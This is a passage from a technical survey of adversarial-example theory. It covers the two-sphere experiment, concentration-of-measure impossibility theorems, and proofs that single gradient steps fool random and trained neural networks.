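where c depends on the training set and the size of the bias but not on x. They train the network until its output is 1 on the inner training points and −1 on the outer ones. We can now work out what happens to the moved points when the radii are 1 and 1.1:

- An inner training point moves outwards by the factor ρ = 1.1. The output becomes 1.1 − 0.1c, which still has the "inner" sign if c is below 11.
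- An outer training point moves inwards by ρ = 1/1.1. The output becomes (0.1c − 1)/1.1, which still has the "outer" sign if c is below 10.

If c is below 10, the network therefore gets every moved training point wrong, but it can still be accurate on new points. If its output at a new inner point is a, it labels both that point and the matching outer point correctly whenever a is between 0 and c/11. The network only has to give weaker outputs on new points than on training points. With the radii of the 2018 paper, the limits on c fall from 10 and 11 to about 3.3 and 4.3, so a wider gap makes the failure easier to avoid.

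The remedy is to increase the output bias, which raises c. Bachmann and colleagues report that a sensible choice of bias removes the problem completely, in theory and in experiments. They also find critical training-set sizes beyond which the failure disappears. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that networks no longer misclassify the moved points so thoroughly when the training set is too large.

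Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from this particular dataset combined with an architecture that favours direction over distance from the centre, and they question its relevance to more realistic data. Their explanation accounts well for the sphere experiment, but it does not affect a theorem that Nagarajan and Kolter prove for a linear classifier whose inputs are mostly noise. In that theorem, the bad dataset comes from reversing the sign of the noise, and the output bias plays no part.

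### Moves that leave the output unchanged

The error at a moved training point is unusual because the true label changes while the network's prediction stays the same. A network that ignores some input directions makes such errors even without bulges around its training points.

In 2018, Tang and colleagues trained a quadratic network with 90 hidden units to separate spheres of radius 0.8 and 1.0 in 100 dimensions. After training on 64 million fresh points, its error rate on 100,000 test points was below 1 in 10,000. With only 90 units, the network must ignore at least ten directions. Starting from an inner point, they kept the 90 coordinates the network uses and enlarged the other ten, which moved the point to the outer sphere without changing the output. Their printed formula gives a norm of about 0.97 instead of 1, but slightly larger changes fix this. For a typical inner point, the shortest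 such move has a length of about 0.40, twice the gap between the spheres.

Random tests are unlikely to reveal the missing directions. For example, a rule could add up the squares of the 90 visible coordinates and classify a point as outer if the total exceeds 0.64. It would make no errors on the inner sphere, where the total can't exceed 0.64, and would misclassify about 8 in a million points on the outer sphere. A test on 100,000 points from both spheres would usually find no errors.

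Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied a similar rule on the original radii of 1 and 1.3. It computes the norm from 490 of the 500 coordinates and compares it with a threshold, which comes out at about 1.13. They attacked it in two ways:

- Starting from an outer point, they moved along the outer sphere until the rule answered "inner". From a typical point this takes a move of about 0.5.
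- Starting from an inner point, they changed only the ten ignored coordinates until the point reached the outer sphere. The rule still answered "inner". This takes a move of about 0.7.

Neither attack works if it starts on the sphere where the other starts. Because the threshold is above 1, the rule can't misclassify a point on the inner sphere, and changing the ignored coordinates can't bring a correctly classified outer point down to a norm of 1. On the spheres, both attacks end in the same error set, the outer points whose visible norm is below the threshold, although Jacobsen and colleagues present the attacks as revealing different failures. A sphere-constrained search starting on the outer sphere could find these errors, but a study that searched only the inner sphere would miss them.

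Robustness to small perturbations doesn't prevent a classifier from missing a change of class. A typical inner point is about 0.14 from this rule's boundary and a typical outer point about 0.16, compared with 0.15 for the perfect rule. By the usual measure the rule is almost ideally robust, yet from any inner point one can reach the outer sphere without changing the rule's answer. The extreme case is a classifier that always gives the same answer. It ignores every direction, so no perturbation can change its output, and it passes every robustness test on the points it gets right. Such tests don't check whether the output changes when it should.

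Jacobsen and colleagues found the same problem with handwritten digits. They altered images to resemble another digit, and 40 people judged the results. Changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 made people see a different digit in 21 percent of cases. All but one of the classifiers kept the old label on these images, including those trained to resist changes of exactly this size.

It is less clear whether robust training makes the problem worse. When the attack changed only a few pixels, an ordinary network agreed with people's new labels on 54 percent of the images where the attack succeeded. A network made robust to few-pixel changes agreed on only 38 percent, but another defended model agreed on 58 percent.

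### Are the spheres undersampled?

In 2018, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell objected that the training points in the original experiment were too sparse to represent the spheres. They also argued that directions leading off the data manifold are a key source of adversarial examples.

They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier is correct on the whole manifold if every point of the manifold is close enough to a training point. On these spheres, close enough means within 0.3, which in 500 dimensions would take more than 10²⁶⁰ training points. Dense sampling is possible on their two circles. With 1,000 training points on each circle, the nearest-neighbour classifier correctly labelled essentially all the adversarial examples made for their networks, even with 500 extra dimensions.

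The quadratic network and the rule based on average distances both succeed without such density because their form suits the task. The quadratic network made no errors when Gilmer and colleagues trained it on fresh points at every step, although 50 million points are far too few to cover the spheres. The rule based on average distances needs only 1,000 inner points.

The amount of data still matters, since the quadratic network made errors when its training set was fixed at one million points. But the size of the training set should be compared with the 125,250 numbers that describe the network's boundary, not with the number of points needed to cover a sphere.

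The objection is harder to dismiss for ReLU networks. They still made errors after training on 50 million fresh points, and no experiment can supply enough data to test whether dense sampling would eliminate these errors. The network's form may also be a cause, since its boundary needs at least about 10⁴² flat pieces just to separate the two spheres. By the same argument, it needs at least 10¹³² pieces to also stay at least 0.075 from both spheres, which is half the ideal margin.

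Sparse sampling is not unique to this experiment. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that realistic training sets leave almost all of the space near a data manifold uncovered. They tested this with two two-dimensional squares, placed a distance of 2 apart in spaces of increasing dimension. Every point on the squares was within a distance of 1 of at least one of the 450 training points. They trained networks to resist perturbations of length 1 around each training point.

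Gradient attacks still found adversarial examples at distances less than 1, and finding them became easier as the number of extra dimensions grew. Raising the number of training points to 6,498 helped, but the networks remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 training points. The networks remained vulnerable because training on perturbed points controls them only inside balls of radius 1 around the training points. In n dimensions, these balls fill at most a fraction π/n of the region within 1 of the squares, or about 0.6 percent when n is 500.

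The quadratic network's success doesn't answer this part of the objection. A sphere has only one direction perpendicular to it at each point, so the two-sphere task can't show what happens when there are hundreds. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports the view of Stutz and colleagues that errors on the manifold are generalisation errors, meaning ordinary mistakes on new data. The errors on the spheres fit that description because they are mistakes on possible data points, however rare. The 2018 paper's theorem limits the distance to mistakes of this kind, but it doesn't cover a network that is correct everywhere on the manifold and wrong just beside it.

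## Theorems for other data distributions

Whether a theorem can cover perfect classifiers depends on its definition of an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) distinguish three definitions that researchers were already using.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Suppose an attacker moves an input x to a nearby point x′. The definitions differ in what they compare with the classifier's label for x′. The attack succeeds if that label differs from:

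- the true label of x′ (the error-region definition),
- the classifier's own label for x (prediction change), or
- the true label of x (corrupted instance).

Gilmer and colleagues use the error-region definition. All three definitions agree whenever the classifier labels x correctly and the move leaves the true label unchanged, as when a correctly classified point moves along its own sphere in the two-sphere task.

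The three definitions of an adversarial example give different results if both classes share one sphere. Suppose the classes are the northern and southern halves of the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, and the classifier is always right. About 97 percent of points lie within 0.1 of the equator. Moving such a point across the equator changes the classifier's label, so about 97 percent of points have an adversarial example within 0.1 under the prediction-change definition. The corrupted-instance definition gives the same figure because the classifier was right about the original point. Under the error-region definition, there are no adversarial examples at any distance because the classifier is also right about the new point.

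The disagreement can also go the other way. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that output "yes" when certain bits in a random string are all 1. Suppose the true rule uses 10 bits, and a classifier uses those 10 and 90 others. The classifier is wrong on about 1 string in 1,000. In a typical string, about half of its 100 bits are 0, so changing its output takes about 50 flips. It therefore looks very robust under the other two definitions. But about 5 flips can change the true answer to "yes" while the classifier still outputs "no". Diochnos and colleagues show that a classic learning algorithm often produces overlong rules like this one.

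### Several classes on one sphere

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, prove a theorem about classes that share a sphere. They use the corrupted-instance definition. Let V be the highest density of a class relative to the uniform density, so that V = 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole sphere and V = 2 for one spread evenly over half of it. Suppose the classifier gives this class's label to at most half of the sphere. For a random point x of the class, the probability is at least

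1 − V√(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

that the classifier mislabels x or gives a different label to some point within ε of it. Here ε is measured along the surface. The straight-line distance is shorter, so the bound holds for that too.

The proof has three steps:

1. Let A be the part of the sphere to which the classifier gives any other label. By assumption, A covers at least half of the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the points within ε of A cover at least as much of the sphere as the points within ε of a half-sphere. At most √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the surface is left over.
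3. A point of the class is safe only if it lies in this leftover part. The density of the class is at most V times the uniform density, so the probability of a safe point is at most V times the size of the leftover part.

Gilmer and colleagues apply the inequality to the set of errors, whereas Shafahi and colleagues apply it to all points that the classifier assigns to another class, including those it assigns correctly, so their theorem also covers perfect classifiers.

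For n = 500, V = 2 and ε = 0.1, the exponential is 0.082 and the guaranteed probability is about 90 percent. The two half-spheres have these values, and their true probability is 97 percent. The difference comes from the estimate in step 2. At ε = 0.2 the guaranteed probability rises to 99.99 percent.

The guarantee weakens as a class becomes more compact. At ε = 0.1 it disappears once V reaches about 19, so it does not apply to a class spread evenly over less than about 5 percent of the sphere.

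The theorem doesn't apply to two concentric spheres, because each class has its own sphere. The theorem requires that a label cover at most half of the sphere, but a good classifier labels the whole inner sphere "inner". The set A is then empty, so moving along the surface never reaches another label.

### The cube and the peak density

Images with brightness values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube rather than on a sphere. For this case, let U be the highest density of a class, with U = 1 if the class is uniform over the whole cube. If the classifier gives the class at most half of the cube, a random point of the class is misclassified or has a differently labelled point within Euclidean distance ε with probability at least

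1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent where it should have π. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* corrects this error.

The proof uses the isoperimetric inequality for normally distributed data. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a standard normal vector gives a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, so this map shrinks every distance to at most 40 percent of its original length.

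The dimension n does not appear in the formula, but typical distances in the cube grow with √n. With 784 pixels, two random points are about 11.4 apart. If U = 1, a change of length 1 is enough for more than 99 percent of points. Spread evenly, that is a change of about 0.036 per pixel. Shafahi and colleagues also bound the number of pixels an attacker has to change. For the same uniform data, changing 60 of the 784 pixels is enough for 98 percent of points.

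The guarantee depends heavily on U, however. If each pixel in a class varies independently and uniformly over half of the brightness range, which is a mild restriction, U is 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. The formula then guarantees nothing until ε exceeds about 13, more than twice the typical distance between two images of the class. For data on a surface with no volume, such as a sphere inside the cube, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to such data, which makes U finite but can leave it enormous.

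Higher resolution does not by itself make robustness harder to achieve. Shafahi and colleagues prove this for handwritten digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. Every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable to changes of length ε on a given share of images if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable to changes of length bε on the same share. Distances between images also grow by a factor of b, so the vulnerability relative to those distances is unchanged, even though n is b² times larger. The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other by enlarging the images or averaging the blocks.

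### Errors in any concentrated distribution

The argument about error sets also works for many distributions other than the sphere. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) replace the isoperimetric inequality with a weaker property, expressed as a function α. The value α(b) is the largest share of the data that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half of the data. A distribution is concentrated if α falls quickly as b grows.

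If the error rate μ(E) is greater than α(b₁), then more than half of the data lies within b₁ of an error. Otherwise, some set S containing at least half of the data would lie farther than b₁ from every error. By the definition of α, at most α(b₁) of the data is farther than b₁ from S. The error set is larger than that, so some error must lie within b₁ of S, which is a contradiction. Applying the definition again to the data within b₁ of an error shows that at most α(b₂) of the data is farther than b₁ + b₂ from an error.

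This proof doesn't require identifying the set with the smallest neighbourhood. The resulting bound is usually looser, however, because often only an upper estimate of α is available. On the 500-dimensional sphere with an error rate of 1 percent, the estimate in the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives b₁ ≈ 0.129, while half the sphere lies within 0.104 of a cap with that error rate.

For many distributions, α(b) is at most k₁ exp(−k₂b²n) for some constants k₁ and k₂, if distances are scaled so that the typical distance between points stays about the same as n grows. At a fixed error rate, the distance to an error then shrinks as 1/√n. Mahloujifar and colleagues list as examples the sphere, normally distributed data, the cube, the solid ball, rotations, permutations and any data with independent coordinates. For permutations and data with independent coordinates, distance is the number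 of places in which two inputs differ.

Diochnos and colleagues had analyzed random bit strings. If a classifier errs on 1 percent of 10,000-bit strings, half of all strings are within about 117 bit flips of an error, while two random strings differ in about 5,000 bits. For data with independent coordinates, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can also find these nearby errors in polynomial time, provided the error rate is not negligible.

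Like the theorem of Gilmer and colleagues, these results don't apply to a classifier without errors. They also require the data to be concentrated, which may not hold for photographs because their pixels are far from independent.

### Images from a smooth generator

Another way to model more realistic data is to assume that a smooth function generates them. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, consider a generator g that turns k independent standard normal numbers into an image. In the simplest case, smooth means that moving the input of g by a distance r moves the image by at most Lr, where L is a constant.

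Any classifier of the images also divides up the generator's inputs, according to the label that each resulting image receives. These inputs are normally distributed, so most of them lie close to an input that leads to a different label. If no label covers more than half of the data, the share of images within a distance η of a differently labelled image is at least

1 − √(π/2) exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83 percent. The second image is also an output of the generator, so these attacks stay on the data manifold. The theorem uses the prediction-change definition, so it also applies to perfect classifiers.

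Classifiers are more vulnerable when there are more classes. According to the full version of the bound, a change of length L is enough to alter the classifier's answer for 68 percent of images with two equally common classes and 89 percent with ten. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that if two classifiers agree on nearly all the data, a single small change usually alters the answers of both.

The generator determines whether 2L is small compared with the length of an image. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average length is about √k. With k = 10,000 and L = 1, the average length is about 100, and a change of 2L = 2 is only 2 percent of that. With k = 100 and L = 5, the average length and the change are both about 10, so the theorem is not useful.

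Fawzi and colleagues point out that, by the same argument, if human vision is robust to small changes, no generator that is both smooth and high-dimensional can describe natural images. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) favor this conclusion in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* and suggest that L may have to be prohibitively large for real images. A continuous generator can't produce the two-sphere data because its outputs form one connected set.

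The same paper also addresses whether adversarial examples have to leave the manifold. From any classifier f, Fawzi and colleagues construct a new one that gives each image the label f gives to the generator's nearest possible output. If a change of length s to a generated image alters the new classifier's answer, then f labels the output nearest the changed image differently from the original. That output is within s of the changed image, and so within 2s of the original. The new classifier is therefore at least half as robust to arbitrary changes as f is to changes along the manifold. In principle, this construction removes most of the extra vulnerability off the manifold, but it requires an accurate generator and a search for the nearest output.

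### When a robust classifier exists

The impossibility theorems that cover perfect classifiers all assume that each class is spread out in some sense. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, instead ask what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists.

They prove that if changes of length ε defeat the classifier on at most a share δ of the data, some class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set of exponentially small volume, at most e^(−nε) times that of the region with its label. This set consists of the class's safe points, which lie at least ε inside the region. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality limits how much volume remains when a region shrinks, and it implies that the safe points fill at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of a region inside the unit ball. For n = 500 and ε = 0.1, this fraction is about 10⁻²³.

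Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is easily confused with concentration of measure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* calls them "localized". Localized data occupy little volume. A distribution is concentrated in the concentration-of-measure sense if almost every point is near any set that is not too small. Uniform data on a sphere have both properties.

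The condition is also weaker than it sounds. Pal and colleagues assume that the data lie in the unit ball and that no permitted change takes a data point outside it. With n = 500 and ε = 0.1, all the data must therefore lie in a ball of radius 0.9, which has only about 10⁻²³ of the unit ball's volume. If a classifier assigns half of the unit ball to each of two classes, the theorem requires no more than this. Data that occupy a tiny volume can still be hard to classify robustly, for instance if two classes occupy the same tiny set.

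The sufficient condition rules this out by requiring the classes to be separate. Suppose each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in some set, and at most γ of its probability within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then there is a classifier that can be fooled by changes of length ε on at most δ + γ of the data. It gives each class's label to all points within ε of that class's set, with some adjustments where these regions overlap. In the two-sphere task, the sets are the spheres, which are 0.3 apart, so the theorem guarantees that a perfectly robust classifier exists for every ε below 0.15.

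Pal and colleagues also construct two classes on a single sphere for which the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no useful bound. Points in the first class lie at an angle from a fixed point P that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1 radians. The second class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The bound fails because the first class has infinite density at P. A robust classifier is still easy to find, because in 500 dimensions almost all of the second class lies near the equator relative to P, about 1.57 radians away. With a boundary 0.6 radians from P, the whole first class and all but fewer than 1 in 10²⁵ points of the second stay correctly classified after any move of up to 0.5 radians.

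Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, uses a pairing argument to show how far apart the classes must be. He pairs points of one class with points of the other that an attacker can reach from them. Any classifier must fail on at least one member of each pair, because it can give only one label to the point where the attacker's move ends. If a share p of each of two equally common classes can be paired, every classifier has an error rate of at least p/2 under attack, however accurate it is without an attack.

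The same reasoning works if the attacker can move both members of a pair to a common point. In the two-sphere task, every inner point has an outer partner on the same ray from the origin. An attacker who can move points by 0.15 can bring both to the same point at norm 1.15, so every classifier fails on at least half of the data under the corrupted-instance definition. The margin of the perfect rule is therefore the best possible.

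### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

A robust classifier may exist even if no practical learning algorithm can find it. Bubeck and colleagues consider four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They give evidence against the data explanation and show that the computational one is possible.

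They prove that if a robust classifier exists among N candidates, a number of examples roughly proportional to log N is enough to find one that is nearly as robust. A moderate number of examples is therefore enough even for an exponentially large set of candidates, but the method may have to compare all of them.

To show that computation can be the obstacle, Bubeck and colleagues construct two classes that look normally distributed in most directions and differ only within a hidden subspace of much lower dimension. Along each axis of this subspace, the points of one class cluster around certain values, and those of the other class cluster around values in between. The clusters are weighted so that many of their averages, such as the mean and variance, exactly match those of a normal distribution. Someone who knows the subspace can separate the classes by a wide margin, but simple statistics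 of the data provide almost no information about where it is.

Bubeck and colleagues then add one more coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. This makes ordinary classification trivial, but an attacker can erase the difference with a change of length ρ. To resist larger changes, a learner has to find the hidden subspace.

The proof of hardness covers algorithms in the statistical query model, which learn only from averages over the data, each known up to a small error. The model includes common methods such as stochastic gradient descent. Any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn a robust classifier for this task, even if the error in each average is exponentially small. Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for every kind of algorithm but can't prove it. They also leave open whether anything similar holds for natural data.

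Bubeck and colleagues note that the simple rule based on the norm is robust in the two-sphere task, so computational hardness does not explain the errors there.

### What each theorem assumes and concludes

The theorems make different assumptions about the data and the classifier, so they do not contradict one another. In the table, "near" means at a distance that is small compared with typical distances in the data, provided the dimension is high enough.

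| Source | Assumption | Conclusion | In the two-sphere task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform data on a sphere, and a classifier with errors that are not extremely rare | Most points are near an error | Applies to networks that make errors |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated data, and a classifier with errors that are not extremely rare | Most points are near an error | Applies to networks that make errors |
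| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes of limited density on one sphere or in a cube, with at most half of the space for the class in question | Most points of the class are misclassified or near a different label | Does not apply |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator with many normal inputs, and no label on more than half of the data | Most images are near another possible image with a different label | Does not apply |
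| Dohmatob | Many points of one class within an attacker's reach of the other | Every classifier fails on a share of the data under attack | No robust classifier once moves reach 0.15 |
| Pal and colleagues, necessary condition | A robust classifier exists | Some class has nearly all its probability in a tiny volume | Both spheres have zero volume |
| Pal and colleagues, sufficient condition | Nearly all of each class is more than 2ε from the others | Some classifier resists changes of length ε | A robust classifier exists for moves below 0.15 |
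| Bubeck and colleagues | Two specially constructed classes | A robust classifier exists, but algorithms based on averages can't find it efficiently | Does not apply, since the norm rule is easy to compute |

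## Theorems on why gradient steps find errors

The isoperimetric theorems guarantee that most points have an error nearby, but not that following the gradient will find it. Suppose a classifier gives every point on the inner sphere the same score, except in one cap, covering a millionth of the surface, where it misclassifies points. In 500 dimensions, a random point is on average 0.21 from this cap, only slightly farther than the errors Gilmer and colleagues found. But the gradient is zero outside the cap, so a gradient search that starts there never moves.

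*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) points out that isoperimetry explains why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why they are so easy to find. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) builds a general framework on the same distinction, separating where errors lie on the data manifold from whether a given search can reach them.

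A theorem about gradient searches requires assumptions about the classifier's slope, and therefore about the network. The first such theorems concern networks with random weights, the state in which networks begin training.

### One step on a random two-layer network

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with one hidden layer of k units. (Sébastien Bubeck was also the first author of the 2018 paper on computational constraints.) Its output is

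f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aⱼψ(wⱼ·x),

where ψ is the activation function, such as ReLU. The entries of each weight vector wⱼ are independent normal numbers with variance 1/n, and each aⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has norm √n, so its coordinates are typically of size 1 and each wⱼ·x is a standard normal number. The sign of f(x) is the predicted label.

A random network has not been trained on any task, so there are no true labels to compare its predictions with. The theorem therefore uses the prediction-change definition, which depends only on the network's own predictions.

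How far an attacker has to move depends on the size of the output and the length of its gradient. Because the signs aⱼ are random, the products of different units cancel on average, and the mean of f(x)² is the mean of ψ(Z)² for a standard normal Z. For ReLU this is 1/2, so the size of the output is typically around 0.7. By the same argument, the mean squared length of the gradient is the mean of ψ′(Z)², which is also 1/2 for ReLU.

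If f were linear, the distance to the decision boundary would be |f(x)| divided by the length of the gradient. For a wide ReLU network, this ratio is distributed like |Z|, so its median is 0.67 and it is below 2 for about 95 percent of networks. These distances are small compared with the norm of the input, which is 22.4 in 500 dimensions.

The function isn't exactly linear, so the proof also has to bound its curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes. For a smooth ψ, the curvature in a fixed direction u is (1/√k) Σ aⱼ(wⱼ·u)²ψ″(wⱼ·x). Each (wⱼ·u)² is about 1/n, and the random signs keep the whole expression at about 1/n too. But the bound has to hold for every direction, and n-dimensional space has exponentially many appreciably different ones. Allowing for all of them raises the bound to 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

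A move of length r therefore changes the gradient by at most about r/√n, which is negligible compared with the gradient itself when r is much smaller than √n. The boundary is only about 1 away, so the function is almost linear over the whole distance the attacker needs to move.

Suppose a gradient step would change f by η if f were linear. Bubeck and colleagues show that the actual change differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient within one step length of x. They choose η with the opposite sign to f(x) and at least ten times its magnitude, and prove that the gradient changes by at most a tenth. If f were linear, its output would move at least 0.9|η| past zero. The error is at most 0.1|η|, so the real output moves at least 0.8|η| past zero. With probability at least 1 − γ, one step of length at most a constant times √log(1/γ) changes the label.

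### How wide the network may be

For smooth activations, the number of hidden units k must exceed a constant that depends on γ and ψ but not on n, and must grow more slowly than exponentially in n. For ReLU, the theorem requires k to be between about n log² n and about exp(n^0.24).

The proof is harder for ReLU because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. In 500 dimensions, a step of length 1 at right angles to x switches only about 1.4 percent of the units, so most of the gradient stays the same. But a carefully chosen tiny step can switch a number of units proportional to n, so the proof requires many more hidden units than inputs (k much larger than n) to ensure that these switches have little effect on the gradient. If the unspecified constant in the lower limit on k were 1, a network with 500 inputs would need about 19,000 hidden units.

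Experiments suggest that the conclusion holds well below this limit. Bubeck and colleagues tested random networks with one to six hidden layers. In networks with one hidden layer and n and k both above about 50, a gradient step changed the label of every input. This success rate alone is weak evidence, because they allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, which in 50 dimensions can be longer than the input. But the average size of the smallest successful step stayed about the same as n and k grew, as the theorem predicts. The same was true of deeper networks, although n and k had to be larger before every attack succeeded.

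The theorem proves a version of the linearity hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues for random networks. It also explains how one perturbation can fool a network on many inputs. For ReLU, the gradient at x is the sum of aⱼwⱼ/√k over the units active at x, which are about half of them. The sum over all units does not depend on x, and it overlaps enough with the gradient at any given x that a step along it can replace a gradient step if it is about √2 times as long.

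Trained networks can be less linear than this. Bubeck and colleagues note that training on adversarial examples can make a network fairly resistant to one-step attacks, but that attacks with many steps still succeed.

### The same step on the sphere

Dividing all lengths by √n restates this result for the unit sphere. The step length is then of order 1/√n, as is the bound of Gilmer and colleagues at a fixed error rate. For a wide ReLU network in 500 dimensions, the average distance to a change of label is about 0.036, which is also the average distance from a random point to an equator.

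The isoperimetric bound concerns random points on the sphere and holds for every classifier with a given error rate, whereas the one-step theorem holds for any given point but only for most random networks.

Bubeck and colleagues let the step leave the sphere, but requiring it to stay there would barely change their result, because their lower bound on the gradient uses only its tangential part. Montanari and Wu calculate that the tangential part has length of order 1 and the radial part has length of order 1/√n. The output at x depends on each weight vector only through its component along x. The other n − 1 components are independent of this one and together contribute nearly all of the gradient.

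The output of a ReLU network without biases scales with its input, so the gradient satisfies ∇f(x)·x = f(x), as Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) note in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. The radial part of the gradient therefore has length |f(x)|/√n. In 500 dimensions that is about 0.03, compared with about 0.7 for the whole gradient, so removing the radial part shortens the gradient by only about 0.1 percent.

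Rescaling also can't change the sign of the output, so one iteration of the sphere-constrained search finds the change of label if the step is long enough. With other activations, rescaling can change the output, but only slightly. In 500 dimensions, rescaling after a tangential step of length 2 moves the point by only 0.09.

### Narrow, deep and convolutional networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first result of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. They assume that each layer is much narrower than the one before, and prove that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, changes the label within a distance of about ‖x‖/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Units switching off along the way could make the gradient vanish, but it doesn't, because a random matrix that greatly reduces the dimension can still produce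 every possible output direction after losing many of its columns.

Daniely and Schacham stress that these adversarial examples come from the network, not the data. Their theorem applies to any distribution of inputs, including distributions for which a robust classifier exists. They also trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to distinguish odd from even handwritten digits, using images scaled to a norm of 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away. This result agrees with the theory, though the theorem doesn't cover trained weights.

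Bubeck and colleagues extended the result to wide two-layer networks and replaced the gradient flow with a single step. Bartlett and colleagues then proved a one-step theorem for ReLU networks of any fixed depth, whose layer widths can differ greatly as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. At each layer, their proof depends most on the narrowest layer up to that point, because everything that later layers receive has passed through it. A space with fewer dimensions has fewer distinct directions, so the worst one is easier to bound.

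Depth does matter, because the constant in the step length grows exponentially with the number of layers. Bartlett and colleagues also prove, conversely, that if the depth grows as a suitable power of n, a random network can compute a nearly constant function, which leaves no labels to change. They don't know how sensitivity declines between these extremes.

The theorem for deep networks also applies only to extremely wide networks. The proof assumes that the narrowest layer has at least about (Cℓ log D)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, D is the largest width and C is a constant. With ℓ = 2 and C = 1, this requires at least about 10^1,800 units per layer. The exponent probably comes from the method of proof, since experiments by Bubeck and colleagues found the same behaviour in networks of ordinary size.

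Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width, so their theorem also covers the infinitely wide limit, in which a random network becomes a random function called a Gaussian process. Their activation functions need not be smooth. The derivative only has to exist and be continuous almost everywhere, and grow no faster than a polynomial. These conditions allow squaring, the activation in the quadratic network of Gilmer and colleagues, although that network adds all its squares with the same sign. The proof has to establish less than the earlier ones because it shows that the function is nearly linear only along the gradient, the direction the attack uses.

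All these networks are fully connected, meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Most image classifiers have been convolutional, applying the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) covers these by returning to isoperimetry, applied to rotations instead of data points. Rotating the weights of a random first layer gives an equally likely network and has the same effect as rotating the input the opposite way. Isoperimetry then implies that if a sizeable share of all rotations of an input leads to each label, most rotations are close to one that changes the label.

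The proof is short and requires no limit on width, but it shows only that the perturbation exists. Daniely says that it provides no algorithm for finding it. The guaranteed distance depends on the number of channels, which are the values that describe each position in the input. For a photograph with three colour values per pixel, the bound is too weak to be useful.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* closed this gap in February 2026 for smooth activations. For an input x with n values, most of them not close to zero, a single gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√n changes the label with probability at least 95 percent. This distance is essentially the smallest possible, since even a random linear classifier requires a move of that order. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, though the paper conjectures that a similar proof would work. It also assumes a fixed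 depth and a number of channels that never increases from one layer to the next, whereas Daniely's result allows any width.

### Why training can favour fragile networks

None of these theorems covers trained networks, because training changes the weights. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) covers trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The training points all have norm √n and are nearly at right angles to one another, as random points on a high-dimensional sphere are.

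These theorems rely on an earlier one about gradient flow on the weights. Once a network without batch normalisation labels every training point correctly, its weights keep growing, because larger weights reduce the cross-entropy further, but their proportions converge. In the limit, the weights, suitably rescaled, satisfy the first-order conditions for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training point a score of at least 1 in favour of its true label.

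Smaller weights sound as though they should make a network more robust, and for a linear classifier they do. Vardi and colleagues give an example in which they do the opposite. Take n training points, one along each axis at distance √n from the origin, and label half of them positive and half negative. Two networks with n hidden units each give every point a score of exactly 1 or −1:

- In the robust network, unit j has the weight vector 2xⱼ/n and a bias of −1. Its input is 1 at its own training point and −1 at all the others. A perturbation shorter than √n/2 can't switch on any other unit, and it can't change the label.
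- In the fragile network, unit j has the weight vector xⱼ/n and no bias. Its input is again 1 at its own point but exactly 0 at all the others, so the slightest push in the right direction switches it on.

To fool the fragile network on a positive point, an attacker adds 4/n times the sum of all the negative points. This raises the output of each of the n/2 negative units by only 4/n, but together they lower the score by 2, from 1 to −1. The perturbation has length 2√2 ≈ 2.8 in any dimension. For n = 500, the robust network withstands any change shorter than 11.2.

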